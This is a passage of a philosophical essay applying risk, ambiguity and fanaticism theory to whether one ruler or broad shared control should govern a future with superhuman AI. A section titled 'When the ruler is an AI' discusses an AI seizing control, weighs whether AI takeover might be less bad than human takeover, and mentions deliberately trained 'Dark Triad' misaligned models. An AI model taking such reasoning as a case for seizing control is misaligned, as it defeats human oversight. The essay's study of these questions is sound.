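If the first view is true, an even split spends half of all resources on things that have no value. It is unclear why someone who wants to do good should care how good her choice is according to a false theory. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, accept that ignorance of ordinary facts can change what we ought to do, but deny that ignorance about morality can. Moral truths also seem to be necessary, so whether pleasure is the only good is not a matter of chance in the way that whether a house burns down is.

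MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of a bet on the thousandth digit of π. The digit could not have been different, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. They also describe Sophie, who is unsure whether a chicken is a person in the sense that would make eating it wrong. She cannot tell whether she lacks facts about chickens' experiences or an understanding of what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

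This reply shows only that moral doubts should count in the same way as other doubts. If both views are linear, it gives us no reason to split resources between them unless we are risk-averse. The reply matters more in practice when one view is satiable, because 1% of resources then gives a 50% chance of something close to the best possible result.

The image of a parliament can also mislead, because a moral theory has no interests and nobody suffers an injustice when it receives no resources. If people have a right to a share of power, that right must rest on something other than our uncertainty about whose values are correct.

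### Our doubts, the public's values and the ruler's doubts

*Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) considers moral uncertainty in the choice of laws and institutions. It separates our own uncertainty about morality from the fact that other people will reach different conclusions. The distinction matters here because a real public divides power according to what people believe, whereas a moral parliament divides it according to how credible we find each view.

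Suppose we still find two linear views equally credible, but 99% of powerholders accept the first. Dividing resources equally among the powerholders is worth 99 if the first view is right and 1 if the second is. The expected value is still 50, but with r(p) = p² the division is worth only 25.5, barely more than the 25 of a random ruler. Broad control protects us from moral error only if enough powerholders hold the views that might turn out to be right. This is a serious worry for beings who cannot speak for themselves. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came from oppressed groups that protested and organised, which chickens cannot do, and which digital minds might never do if their designers made them enjoy servitude.

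A ruler's own doubts about values can have some of the same effect as sharing power. Take the satiable and linear views again, and suppose the ruler maximises expected choiceworthiness on the scale where both have a best future of 100. If he favours the satiable view, a credence of about 5% in the linear view is enough to make him prefer the division worth 95 on the satiable view and 99 on the linear view to giving his favourite everything. If he favours the linear view, he needs only about 1% credence in the satiable one. Between two linear views, however, he would give everything to the one he finds more likely, even if his credence in it were only 51%.

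A sole ruler's doubts also matter only if he cares about being right. Forethought distinguishes someone who wants to help the poor, and would go on doing so even if she learned that something else was better, from someone who wants to do whatever is best. A ruler of the first kind could admit that he might be wrong and carry on regardless. People often reconsider their values because others press them to. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it under strong pressure from the US government. A sole ruler would face no such pressure, though it does not always improve people's values.

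Suppose a ruler has a probability t of discovering which of the two linear views is right and acting on it, and otherwise adopts one at random. His expected value is 50 + 50t, so a risk-neutral chooser prefers him to an even split whenever t is above zero. A chooser with r(p) = p² values him at 25(1 + t)², and prefers him only if t is above about 41%. This comparison assumes that the people who share power learn nothing. If they could also discover the right view and act on it together, the ruler would need a better chance of doing so to be preferred.

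## Ambiguity aversion: not knowing a ruler's values or the odds

A cautious chooser who wants a ruler only if the ruler's chance of discovering the right values is above 41% needs to know roughly what that chance is, and nobody does. The calculations so far have used exact probabilities, but an honest adviser might say only that the chance is somewhere between 10% and 80%. Such odds are *ambiguous*. Ambiguity-averse people seem to have a further reason to share power, since we know so little about what a ruler with superhuman AI would do. But we also know very little about how several powers with superhuman AI would treat one another.

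### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example of ambiguity comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow, but you don't know how many of each. You draw one ball and can win $100 by betting on its colour.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
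| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. No exact probability for black is consistent with both choices, because the first suggests that black is less likely than red and the second suggests that it is more likely.

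The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball loses both single-colour bets and wins both two-colour bets, so it should not affect either choice. Ellsberg tried the example on leading decision theorists, including Leonard Savage, whose theory treats the principle as a requirement of rationality. Savage made the popular choices and stuck to them. A minority of people deliberately chose the unknown odds, and Ellsberg considered this just as reasonable.

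REU cannot explain these choices, because it still gives each event a single probability.

### Three rules for unknown odds

Someone who doesn't know the odds can work with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* pictures the set as a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. For the urn, one member thinks there are no black balls, another thinks there is one, and so on up to 60. Each member can calculate an expected value for every option, but the chooser still has to combine their figures.

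The most cautious way to do so is *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler set out in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The chooser finds each option's lowest expected value across the members of the set and picks the option where that value is highest. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the lowest expected value is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the chooser picks red. In the second choice, it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the chooser picks "black or yellow". These are the popular choices.

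Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms must choose this way. Under one of the axioms, if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either alone. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow both have unknown odds, but if you toss a fair coin to decide which to take, your chance of winning is one in three however many black balls there are.

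The *α-rule* is less extreme. It gives an option the value

α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

where α is between 0 and 1. An ambiguity-averse chooser has an α above 0.5, and with an α of 1 she follows maxmin.

Under both rules, only the most pessimistic and most optimistic members of the committee count, however credible the others are. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a *smooth* rule that counts everyone. The chooser decides how likely each member is to be right, applies a function φ to each member's expected value, and averages the results, weighted by those likelihoods. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as values rise, a low expected value pulls the average down more than an equally credible high one pulls it up, so the chooser is ambiguity-averse.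 The paper describes maxmin as the extreme case in which this aversion is infinite.

### One ruler or many, with unknown odds

Suppose one ruler would create a future worth 100 with a probability somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5, and otherwise a future worth 0. Broad control would create a future worth 30 unless a conflict reduced it to 0. The table shows each option's value under the α-rule, for a narrow and a wide range of probabilities of conflict.

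| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 5 | 50 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Broad control, chance of conflict 0.1 to 0.2 | 24 | 27 | 25.5 | 24.8 |
| Broad control, chance of conflict 0 to 0.9 | 3 | 30 | 16.5 | 9.8 |

When the chance of conflict is between 0.1 and 0.2, a chooser who gives equal weight to the best and worst cases narrowly prefers the ruler. The options are equally good when 50 − 45α = 27 − 3α, or when α is about 0.55, so even slight ambiguity aversion is enough to make her share power.

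The smooth rule can give the same answer. Suppose the chooser finds the two ends of each range equally credible, rules out everything in between, and uses the square root as φ. The ruler's possible expected values, 5 and 50, have square roots of about 2.24 and 7.07. These average 4.65, the square root of 21.7, so the ruler is worth 21.7 to her. Broad control is worth 25.5 by the same method, so she prefers it. But she would switch to the ruler if she became more than about 58% confident that his chance of success was 0.5 rather than 0.05. Under the α-rule, a change in her confidence makes no difference unless she rules out one end of the range.

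If the chance of conflict could be anything from 0 to 0.9, the ruler is the better choice at every α, because his best and worst cases are both better. This is because the new range for conflict includes some terrible odds and only slightly better ones. Ambiguity aversion still counts against him because his range is wider, and his lead shrinks from 20 to 2 as α rises from 0 to 1.

Ambiguity aversion favours a ruler only when we can estimate his expected value more precisely than that of broad control. Suppose we had studied one candidate closely and could put his chance of success between 0.2 and 0.25, while the chance of conflict was between 0 and 0.4. The ruler's expected value would be between 20 and 25, and that of broad control between 18 and 30. A chooser with an α of 0.5 would choose broad control, and one with an α above about 0.71 would choose the ruler.

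Risk aversion can change these results again. A chooser with r(p) = p² can calculate an REU for each possible probability and then apply the α-rule. The original ruler's REU ranges from 0.25 to 25. If the chance of conflict could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, the REU of broad control ranges from 0.3 to 30, so broad control now wins at every α. In the worst case, the ruler has a 5% chance of success and broad control has a 10% chance, and squaring reduces the smaller chance proportionally more.

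### When sharing power spreads the bet

Buchak has worked out when ambiguity aversion gives donors a reason to divide their money between charities. Suppose someone can give $200 to one of two charities or divide it between them. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's method works and 1 unit if it doesn't, and each method's chance of working could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units.

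If the methods depend on rival scientific theories, the two chances might always add up to 1. Splitting the money then has an expected value of exactly 3, and an ambiguity-averse donor prefers it. If the chances are unconnected, both might be 0.25 or both 0.75. Splitting still has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5, so a donor who follows the α-rule has no reason to split. A donor who follows the smooth rule may have some reason to, because it is less likely that both charities have poor odds than that one does.

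Sharing power between two groups similarly removes ambiguity if anything that lowers one group's chance of being right raises the other's. This could be true of groups with opposing moral views. Sharing power doesn't reduce doubts that apply equally to everyone, such as whether power corrupts.

Sharing control doesn't remove ambiguity about people in general. Suppose we know only that between 10% and 40% of people would use resources perfectly and that the rest would waste them. If perfect use of all resources is worth 100, a randomly chosen ruler has an expected value between 10 and 40. Giving everyone an equal share, with no trade, removes the luck of who is chosen, but the result could still be anywhere from 10 to 40. A risk-averse chooser prefers the equal division, while someone who is only ambiguity-averse is indifferent. For her, the case for sharing depends on whether we know less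 about the person who would take power than about the public.

### What nobody knows about a ruler

We probably do know less about the ruler. Nobody has yet held secure power with superhuman advice, and we don't know what kind of person would get it.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* describes dictators such as Hitler, Mao and Stalin in terms of the "Dark Tetrad", the well-studied traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most dictators spent enormous resources on personality cults. *What is malevolence?* argues that the long-term future would be in some danger even if the people who controlled the most powerful AI were only about as malevolent as everyone else, and it expects people in power to be more malevolent than that.

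*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues instead that much of dictators' cruelty comes from having to keep power, as the optimist does in the debate about secure power. ("CEV" stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want if he knew more and had thought for longer.) If the essay is right, that cruelty is weak evidence of what a ruler would do once nobody could remove him. Seizing power with AI might also require more technical foresight and less bullying, which would make past dictators a poor guide.

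Both explanations could be partly true, because a job that requires cruelty attracts people who don't mind being cruel. How bad a secure ruler would be depends on how much of the cruelty would remain once he no longer needed it, and we can't learn that from history. Someone who thinks the record is clear enough might put the ruler's chance of success between 0.05 and 0.1. She would know his odds quite well and reject him simply because they were bad.

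### When the ruler is an AI

An AI system might also seize control for itself. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares this with a takeover by a person. Davidson starts with a typical AI and a typical human, and expects the AI to meet human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. The models of early 2025 seemed to him much nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

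But anyone who seizes power probably has worse values than average. This matters especially for AI, because its values could vary far more than human ones. Suppose we score values from 0 to 100. A person is equally likely to score 40, 50 or 60, and an AI is equally likely to score 20, 60 or 100. The AI has the higher average, 60 against 50, but if only those who score below 45 would seize power, a human ruler scores 40 and an AI ruler 20.

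Davidson qualifies this argument. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on their willingness to cooperate and respect the law. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. A person who took over would probably be self-obsessed and might be sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous mistakes in handling threats, though a human ruler could also avoid them by following AI advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, but he calls his work a rough research note.

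Davidson is less sure about future AI systems, because more of their training may come from automated tasks such as programming, which reward productivity instead of kindness. An AI trained mostly this way might use large parts of the future for things that people would consider worthless. One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* on the forum LessWrong thought he was right only if it is easy to give AI good values.

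AI systems can also have some of the traits that Davidson fears in people. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, found that further training on narrow material can make language models behave like antisocial people. They created these models deliberately to study them, so the result shows that such an AI is possible, not that it is likely.

Davidson treats ignorance about AI as a wide spread of possible values. An ambiguity-averse chooser would also mind that the odds of those values are unknown. We have met many people, so we have some idea how common cruelty and kindness are, but nobody knows how likely an AI is to score 20 rather than 100. This chooser would therefore rate a typical AI lower than its average score suggests. It is harder to say whether she would prefer a human ruler, because we have no experience of people who have seized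 control of the world.

### What nobody knows about shared power

Broad control seems more familiar. People have shared power in many ways for centuries, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. We can also ask people what they want, and a large public will want much the same things as the population we surveyed.

This experience comes from a world without superhuman AI. Nobody has seen rival powers use AI to invent weapons or make unbreakable commitments, so a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for the chance of a catastrophic conflict is probably too narrow.

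Even when the chance of conflict is known within a narrow range, the chooser may reject broad control if conflict is bad enough. If conflict is worth −100 instead of 0, a chance of conflict between 0.1 and 0.2 gives broad control an expected value between 4 and 17. The original ruler's range of 5 to 50 is better at both ends, so the chooser prefers him at every α. But if his failures are worth −30 instead of 0, his range is −23.5 to 35, and the chooser again prefers broad control once α is above about 0.4. An ambiguity-averse chooser thus needs to judge how bad each kind of failure would be, as well as which odds are less certain.

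### Who decides which odds are possible?

The most serious objection is that the choice of probabilities largely determines the answer. If we raise the ruler's lowest chance of success from 0.05 to 0.25 in the original example, he ranks higher at every α, even when the chance of conflict is only 0.1 to 0.2. Anyone can therefore adjust the range to get the conclusion they want. Including every possible probability would avoid favouritism, but both options would then have a maxmin value of 0, so maxmin couldn't rank one above the other.

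Further evidence may not help much if the starting range of probabilities is very wide. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses this problem for people who hold a set of probabilities and revise each one as they learn. If the set includes probabilities that hardly change in response to evidence, the range will stay wide whatever people learn.

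Klibanoff and colleagues also object that maxmin doesn't separate ignorance from caution. Someone with a wide set of probabilities might know very little, or might know a lot and be very cautious. Under the smooth rule, people can debate the evidence for each probability separately from how cautious to be. The economist Larry Epstein disputed this advantage with thought experiments like Ellsberg's, but the reply *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* argues that the model handles them without difficulty.

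The smooth rule still requires the chooser to say how likely each set of odds is. If she can say that the ruler's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, she could take the average, 0.275, and use ordinary expected utility. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that a best guess of 20% about which expert is right is much less informed than a known 20% chance in a lottery, and someone might reasonably be more cautious about the guess.

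A chooser can also avoid some arguments about the exact range by asking what would change her mind. In the original example, if the ruler's chance of success could be as low as 0.05, a maxmin chooser prefers broad control unless the chance of conflict could be above about 83%. She only has to judge whether she can rule out a chance that high. This helps less when α is near 0.55, where small changes to the range can reverse the choice.

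Some critics object to ambiguity aversion itself. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that existing theories fail to show why the choices most people make in Ellsberg's experiments are rational. He proposes that a rational person should look for a robust option instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. An option's robustness depends on the alternatives, so he accepts that adding a new option could legitimately change how the person ranks the others.

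*Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) argues that not knowing the odds can make Ellsberg's popular choices permissible, but cannot by itself explain why someone prefers them. The same applies to the choice between one ruler and broad control. Broad control is better if the ruler's chance of success is 0.05, and the ruler is better if it is 0.5, so ignorance of the odds alone permits either choice. Someone who wants to share power because a ruler's values are unknown therefore has to defend her dislike of unknown odds. Ellsberg thought that people who prefer unknown odds are no less reasonable than those who dislike them.

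## Astronomical stakes: what changes when the amounts at risk are enormous

On a linear view, a score of 100 might stand for flourishing civilisations across 20 billion galaxies. Under risk-weighted expected utility, such large stakes don't give us more reason to be careful and share power, because the theory's rankings don't depend on the size of the stakes.

### Why size alone settles nothing

REU adds up improvements, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on probabilities. If we multiply every outcome by a million, every improvement becomes a million times as large and the weights stay the same, so the REU is also a million times as large. With r(p) = p², the REU of the random ruler goes from −0.8 to −800,000, and that of calm broad control goes from 20 to 20 million. Expected value scales the same way. Someone choosing between the ruler and shared power should therefore make the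 same choice for the galaxies as for a small island with the same odds.

Raising the stakes can change the ranking if some of the goods involved stay the same size. The screened ruler has an expected value of 28, against 20 for calm broad control. Suppose that putting him in power would violate the rights of people alive today, a loss of 10 points. His total falls to 18, so a risk-neutral chooser shares power. If the future becomes a thousand times as valuable and the loss stays at 10, the totals are 27,990 and 20,000, and the violation no longer affects the choice. Present-day benefits of a ruler, such as ending a war, would also stop affecting it.

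Someone who thinks rights and legitimacy should still count can treat them as limits on what anyone may do for the sake of a better future, instead of weighing them against the value of that future. She could also point out that a permanent dictatorship would wrong future people too, so the total wrong would grow with the population.

The good and bad outcomes may also grow at different rates. Suppose the brilliant rulers would produce a future worth G and the cruel ones a future worth −B, while the middling ones stay at +10. The random ruler's expected value is 6 + 0.2G − 0.2B, and his REU with r(p) = p² is 6 + 0.04G − 0.36B. If both extremes are vast, a risk-neutral chooser prefers him to any modest future when G is larger than B, but the cautious chooser does so only when G is larger than 9B. Now suppose ten times as many resources turn out to be within reach, and a public would ignore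 them and stay at 20. If only the brilliant rulers would use them, the random ruler's REU rises to 35.2 and even the cautious chooser prefers him. If the cruel rulers would use them too, his REU falls to −62.

### Utility with a ceiling

A chooser who follows expected utility theory can be sensitive to scale. Suppose broad control would produce x for certain, and a ruler would produce either 3x or nothing, with equal chances. If an outcome worth v has a utility of v/(v + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, the chooser prefers the ruler when x is below about 33 and broad control when it is above. At x = 1, the expected utilities are 0.010 for broad control and 0.015 for the ruler. At x = 1,000, they are 0.91 and 0.48, because tripling such a large amount adds little utility. By contrast, a chooser who maximizes REU with r(p) = p² and utility equal to value prefers broad control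 whatever x is, because the ruler's REU is always 0.75x.

Not every utility function with diminishing returns works like this. With the square-root function from the galaxies example, multiplying all the quantities by a million multiplies every utility by a thousand, which doesn't change how the options rank. No bounded function has this property, so anyone who uses one has to decide how much of a good there must be before more of it hardly matters.

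They also have to decide whether there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If only good outcomes have a limit, the bad ones determine the choice once the stakes are large enough. Someone choosing this way would rank one ruler above broad control with conflict, because a bad outcome of −30 is less terrible than one of −100, and would rank both below certain extinction.

### Long shots at a vast good

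The fanaticism discussed earlier came from moral theories with enormous stakes, but enormous outcomes can cause the same trouble within a single theory. A way of choosing is fanatical if, for any certain good and any tiny probability, it prefers that probability of some sufficiently large good to the certain one, as risk-neutral choice does.

Risk aversion makes long shots less attractive, but a large enough prize can always make up for that. Suppose a public would fill only the Milky Way, which is worth 1, while a ruler has a small chance of filling all 20 billion reachable galaxies and otherwise achieves nothing. A risk-neutral chooser prefers the ruler if his chance of success is above 1 in 20 billion. A risk-averse chooser who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² prefers him if it is above about 1 in 141,000. For example, a chance of 1 in 1,000 gets a weight of only 1 in 1,000,000, but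 the ruler is still worth 20,000.

The same chooser gives small chances of disaster more weight than their probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a vast evil gets a weight of about 2 in 1,000. If the ruler might also fill the galaxies with equally intense misery, she prefers him only when he is about 2,000 times more likely to produce the good future than the bad one.

### Futures with no expected value

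Hayden Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the future's expected value may be undefined. He starts from three claims that many philosophers accept: a life counts equally whenever it is lived, a world is better if it contains more total value, and we should compare risky options by their expected value.

Some prospects have no expected value even though every outcome is finite. In the *Pasadena game*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives

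1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the terms add up to about 0.69, but we can get any total by rearranging them, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one. The Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + v²)), also has no well-defined average. Although it is symmetrical around 0, its positive half contributes plus infinity and its negative half minus infinity, and the two don't cancel.

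Any gamble that includes one of these prospects also has no expected value, so if there is any chance that the future contains a Pasadena game, the future as a whole has none. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument, because we might reasonably claim to know that nobody will ever play such a game. He puts more weight on a model of the distant future in which civilisation spreads into isolated clusters. The expansion of space eventually carries the clusters beyond each other's reach, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. Total value depends on how many years the clusters last in total, and on whether life in them is good or bad on average.

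Wilkinson simplifies the result into what he calls the *Aquila game*, with the density

a/(b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. Its tails shrink very slowly. A future a hundred times as valuable is only about a tenth as likely, so the extremes contribute more and more to the average. In a skewed version, good futures are more likely than bad ones, or the reverse.

The model is speculative, and it produces the Aquila game's finite but very long tails only when clusters multiply and die out at equal rates. If they die out faster than they multiply, the expected total is finite. If they multiply faster, there is some chance that they never die out, which would mean infinite value, and Wilkinson sets infinite values aside. However, uncertainty about the rates can bring the problem back even if clusters die out faster, because the expected total is then inversely proportional to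 the gap between the rates, and its average is infinite if all small gaps are equally likely.

### Extending expected value, or abandoning it

If the future has no expected value, expected value theory can't rank any option above another. It can't even tell us that two identical options are equally good, or that it is better to save a child's life than to do nothing. Wilkinson's solution is *Invariant Value Theory*. We cut off the best and worst outcomes, leaving out an equally small probability ε at each end, and calculate the expected value of the rest. Then we let ε shrink towards zero and see where the result settles. The symmetrical Aquila game gets a value of 0. A stronger version compares two options directly, matching the median outcome of one with the median of the other, and so on outwards. If v_A(P) is the value that A has a probability P of not exceeding, then A is at least as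 good as B when the limit, as ε goes to 0, of

∫ (v_A(P) − v_B(P)) dP, from ε to 1 − ε,

is at least zero.

The stronger version violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not change their ranking. Independence is closely related to the sure-thing principle, and critics criticize REU for a similar violation, so risk neutrality loses some of its advantage here. Wilkinson replies that any theory that satisfies Independence in these cases must violate some other very plausible condition. Cutting both ends equally may also seem arbitrary, but he points out that no other order values every symmetrical prospect at its midpoint.

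Risk-sensitive theories can also avoid the problem. A utility function that flattens towards both extremes can give the Aquila game a finite expected utility. *The unexpected value of the future*, in its 2022 working paper version (Wilkinson 2022), used a fourth root, which is flat enough. The 2026 version prints a square root, probably by mistake, since the game's utilities would then have tails like those of the Cauchy distribution, and their expected value would still be undefined.

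A function that flattens towards very bad outcomes makes a chooser willing to gamble with them. She might risk a hell twice as large for an even chance of avoiding hell altogether, which isn't the kind of caution behind the argument for pluralism. Ordinary REU fails for the opposite reason. With r(p) = p², the good half of the Cauchy distribution contributes only about 0.22, but the bad half still contributes minus infinity. Wilkinson suggests applying REU to the good and bad halves separately, working outwards from zero, but expects REU's defenders to find this ad hoc. He also objects that Buchak's theory is meant to respect people's own attitudes to risk, whereas this solution would impose one on everyone.

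His emphasis changed between the 2022 and 2026 versions of the paper. The 2022 abstract mentioned "a surprising argument in favour of risk aversion", but in the paper itself he preferred to extend expected value theory, and concluded that improving the long-term future is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else. The 2026 version is more careful and no longer mainly about longtermism. In it he accepts that another extension, Principal Value Theory, can also handle the Aquila game, which he had denied in 2022. He also allows that every extension might fail under more complicated models of the future, which would revive the argument for risk sensitivity.

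Both versions imply that even a slight increase in the chance of a good long-run future outweighs any finite benefit today. If choosing a particular ruler would increase that chance at all, the increase would outweigh any violation of present rights that we count as finitely bad.

### Two controllers with long tails

Suppose that the future would have Aquila-like tails under either kind of control. If broad control gave a higher chance of the long-tailed good futures and a lower chance of the bad ones, it could dominate, and we would need no theory of risk. (Uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe can also create dominance.) The harder case is a ruler who makes both extremes more likely:

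| | One ruler | Broad control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a long-tailed good future | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a long-tailed bad future | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Good chance minus bad chance | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Good chance squared minus bad chance squared | 0.09 | 0.0525 |

If there is any limit to how good or bad a future can be, both options have expected values. When the limit is high enough, those values depend almost entirely on the difference between the two chances, so a risk-neutral chooser prefers broad control. The stronger version of Invariant Value Theory favours the ruler. It compares outcomes at the same percentile, and with these tails, doubling the chance of a long-tailed future quadruples the value at each extreme percentile, so the ranking depends on the squares of the chances.

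Both methods are meant to be risk-neutral, but they disagree about this kind of choice. Which one applies depends on whether value has a limit, and nobody knows where such a limit would be. A cautious chooser with r(p) = p² gets a clearer answer if there is a limit. If it is high enough, the bad tail outweighs everything else, so she picks whichever controller is less likely to produce a long-tailed bad future. On these numbers she picks broad control, but she would pick the ruler if rival powers carrying out threats against each other were the more likely source of vast suffering.

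### Ignoring tiny probabilities

We could avoid many of these problems by treating probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in a million, as zero. People already do this when they cross a road or take a flight. It seems unwise to let guesses about smaller probabilities decide who governs, because nobody can tell whether a strange future has a chance of 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion, and the difference changes its expected value a thousandfold.

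But small chances that are ignored one at a time can add up to a much larger one. If each of 1,000 possible plotters has a 1 in 2 million chance of seizing power, someone who considers them separately ignores them all, although together they add up to a risk of about 1 in 2,000. She would also see no benefit in removing one of these risks, even if she had to give up nothing to do so. We can avoid the first problem by adding up the chances of all the routes to similar outcomes and ignoring only the extreme ends of the whole distribution. This amounts to stopping Wilkinson's calculation at a fixed ε instead of letting ε shrink to zero. The result then depends heavily on ε. In a skewed Aquila game, lowering ε from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion makes the calculated value about a thousand times as large.

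There is also an argument for taking long shots seriously. Suppose we can trade a certain good for a 99% chance of one a hundred times as large. That seems a good trade, and so does giving up another 1% of our remaining chance for a further hundredfold gain. After 1,000 such trades, we have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting anything. Anyone who prefers the original certain good to this final gamble has to reject at least one of the trades. A chooser with r(p) = p² accepts them all, while one with bounded utility stops once the prize's utility is close to the upper bound.

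Wilkinson thinks it is wildly overconfident to give humanity no chance of surviving into the very distant future, so we can't easily dismiss his model by claiming to know it is false. But we can accept some chance of survival without accepting his account of what happens afterwards, so a threshold could still exclude the most extreme outcomes.

In Forethought's model, ignoring chances below a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would favour sharing power, because a random ruler has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the right values, while a group of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of including at least one person who has them. This threshold would make no difference to the choice between a ruler with a 20% chance of being cruel and a group of powers with a 20% chance of catastrophic conflict.

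## Background uncertainty: whether value elsewhere makes this risk small

The universe may contain a great deal of value that nobody on Earth can affect, such as the lives of animals that died long ago or of aliens in galaxies we will never reach. Someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much of this there is. This *background uncertainty* can affect who should control humanity's future, even though it stays the same whatever we choose. In *Exceeding Expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020) shows that enough of it can oblige even a very cautious chooser to take the option with the higher expected value.

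### How a gamble comes to dominate

Suppose a cautious chooser can take a certain 0 or a gamble with an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 100. The gamble's expected value is 10, but with r(p) = p² its REU is −45, so the chooser refuses it. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the gamble can end above or below 0.

Now suppose the total also includes an unknown amount of background value, with the same probabilities whichever option she picks. Suppose this amount follows a *Laplace distribution*, which peaks at 0 and falls away exponentially on both sides. The distribution's *scale* sets its width, and half of the probability lies within about 0.7 scales of 0. The chooser can no longer guarantee a total of 0. She can only compare how the options change her chance of reaching any given total.

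The gamble is most likely to fail this comparison among very low totals. There, losing 100 multiplies the chance of ending below a given level by e^(100/scale), while gaining 120 multiplies it by e^(−120/scale). The gamble makes terrible totals no more likely if these multipliers average at most 1:

E[exp(−gain/scale)] ≤ 1.

With a Laplace background, any gamble that passes this test dominates the certain 0, because the comparison is no harder at higher totals. With a scale of 1,000, the average is 0.996, so the gamble passes. The chance of a total below −2,000, for example, falls from 6.77% to 6.74%. With a scale of 100, the average is about 1.51, so the gamble fails, and the chance of a total below −200 rises from 6.8% to 10.2%.

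| Scale of the background | E[exp(−gain/scale)] | Does the gamble dominate? | Change in REU from taking it, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background | – | No | −45 |
| 100 | 1.51 | No | −14.7 |
| 300 | 1.03 | No | +0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | Yes | +7.0 |

The gamble becomes stochastically dominant at a scale of about 600. Above that scale, every theory that respects stochastic dominance recommends it, including REU with any risk function and expected utility theory with any utility function that rises with total value. A chooser with r(p) = p² already switches to the gamble at a scale of about 300. Someone who cares only about the difference her own act makes can ignore the background.

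Tarsney uses the story of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, to answer the objection that it is absurd for distant galaxies to affect a decision that cannot affect them. Methuselah can have 100 more happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable, since the first guarantees him 100 years. Then he learns that a magic box will add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. Neither option now guarantees him 100 years, and the riskier one gives him a better chance of reaching that or any other total. Tarsney thinks Methuselah should clearly take it, and that someone who cares about total welfare is in the same position when the extra years belong to strangers.

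### What the result requires

Tarsney's theorem assumes that total value is the value the choice produces plus the background value, and that the two are statistically independent. These assumptions fit a linear view of value better than a satiable one, because on a satiable view the value of our future may depend on how much good already exists elsewhere.

The background must also have what Tarsney calls *large tails*. This means that |β′(x)|/β(x), where β(x) is the background's probability density, never exceeds some finite limit, so extreme totals cannot become rarer at an ever faster rate. A Laplace distribution just meets this condition, but a bell curve fails it, however wide it is. Far enough out on a bell curve, each further drop of 100 makes a total rarer by a larger factor than the last, so the possibility of losing 100 eventually counts for more than anything the gamble offers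 in return.

Finally, the background must be wide compared with the range of results at stake. If one option has a higher expected value than another, it will always dominate once a large-tailed background is stretched far enough. Tarsney's general theorem guarantees this when the ratio of expected gains to expected losses exceeds the largest factor by which the background's density changes over the range of possible payoffs. In the example, the expected gain is 60 and the expected loss is 50, a ratio of 1.2, and the payoffs span 220 points. The theorem guarantees dominance at scales above about 1,200, twice the scale the exact test requires.

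Long shots need a much wider background before they stochastically dominate safer options. Tarsney compares saving a few lives for certain with a small chance of saving an astronomical number. The long shot cannot dominate if its chance of success is below a certain threshold. That threshold is roughly the number of lives saved for certain divided by the width of the middle half of the background. If the certain option saves 10 lives and the width is a billion lives, the threshold is around 1 in 100 million, however many lives the long shot could save. Tarsney concludes that we may decline long shots below the threshold, because he thinks the only rational requirement on risky choices is to reject stochastically dominated options.

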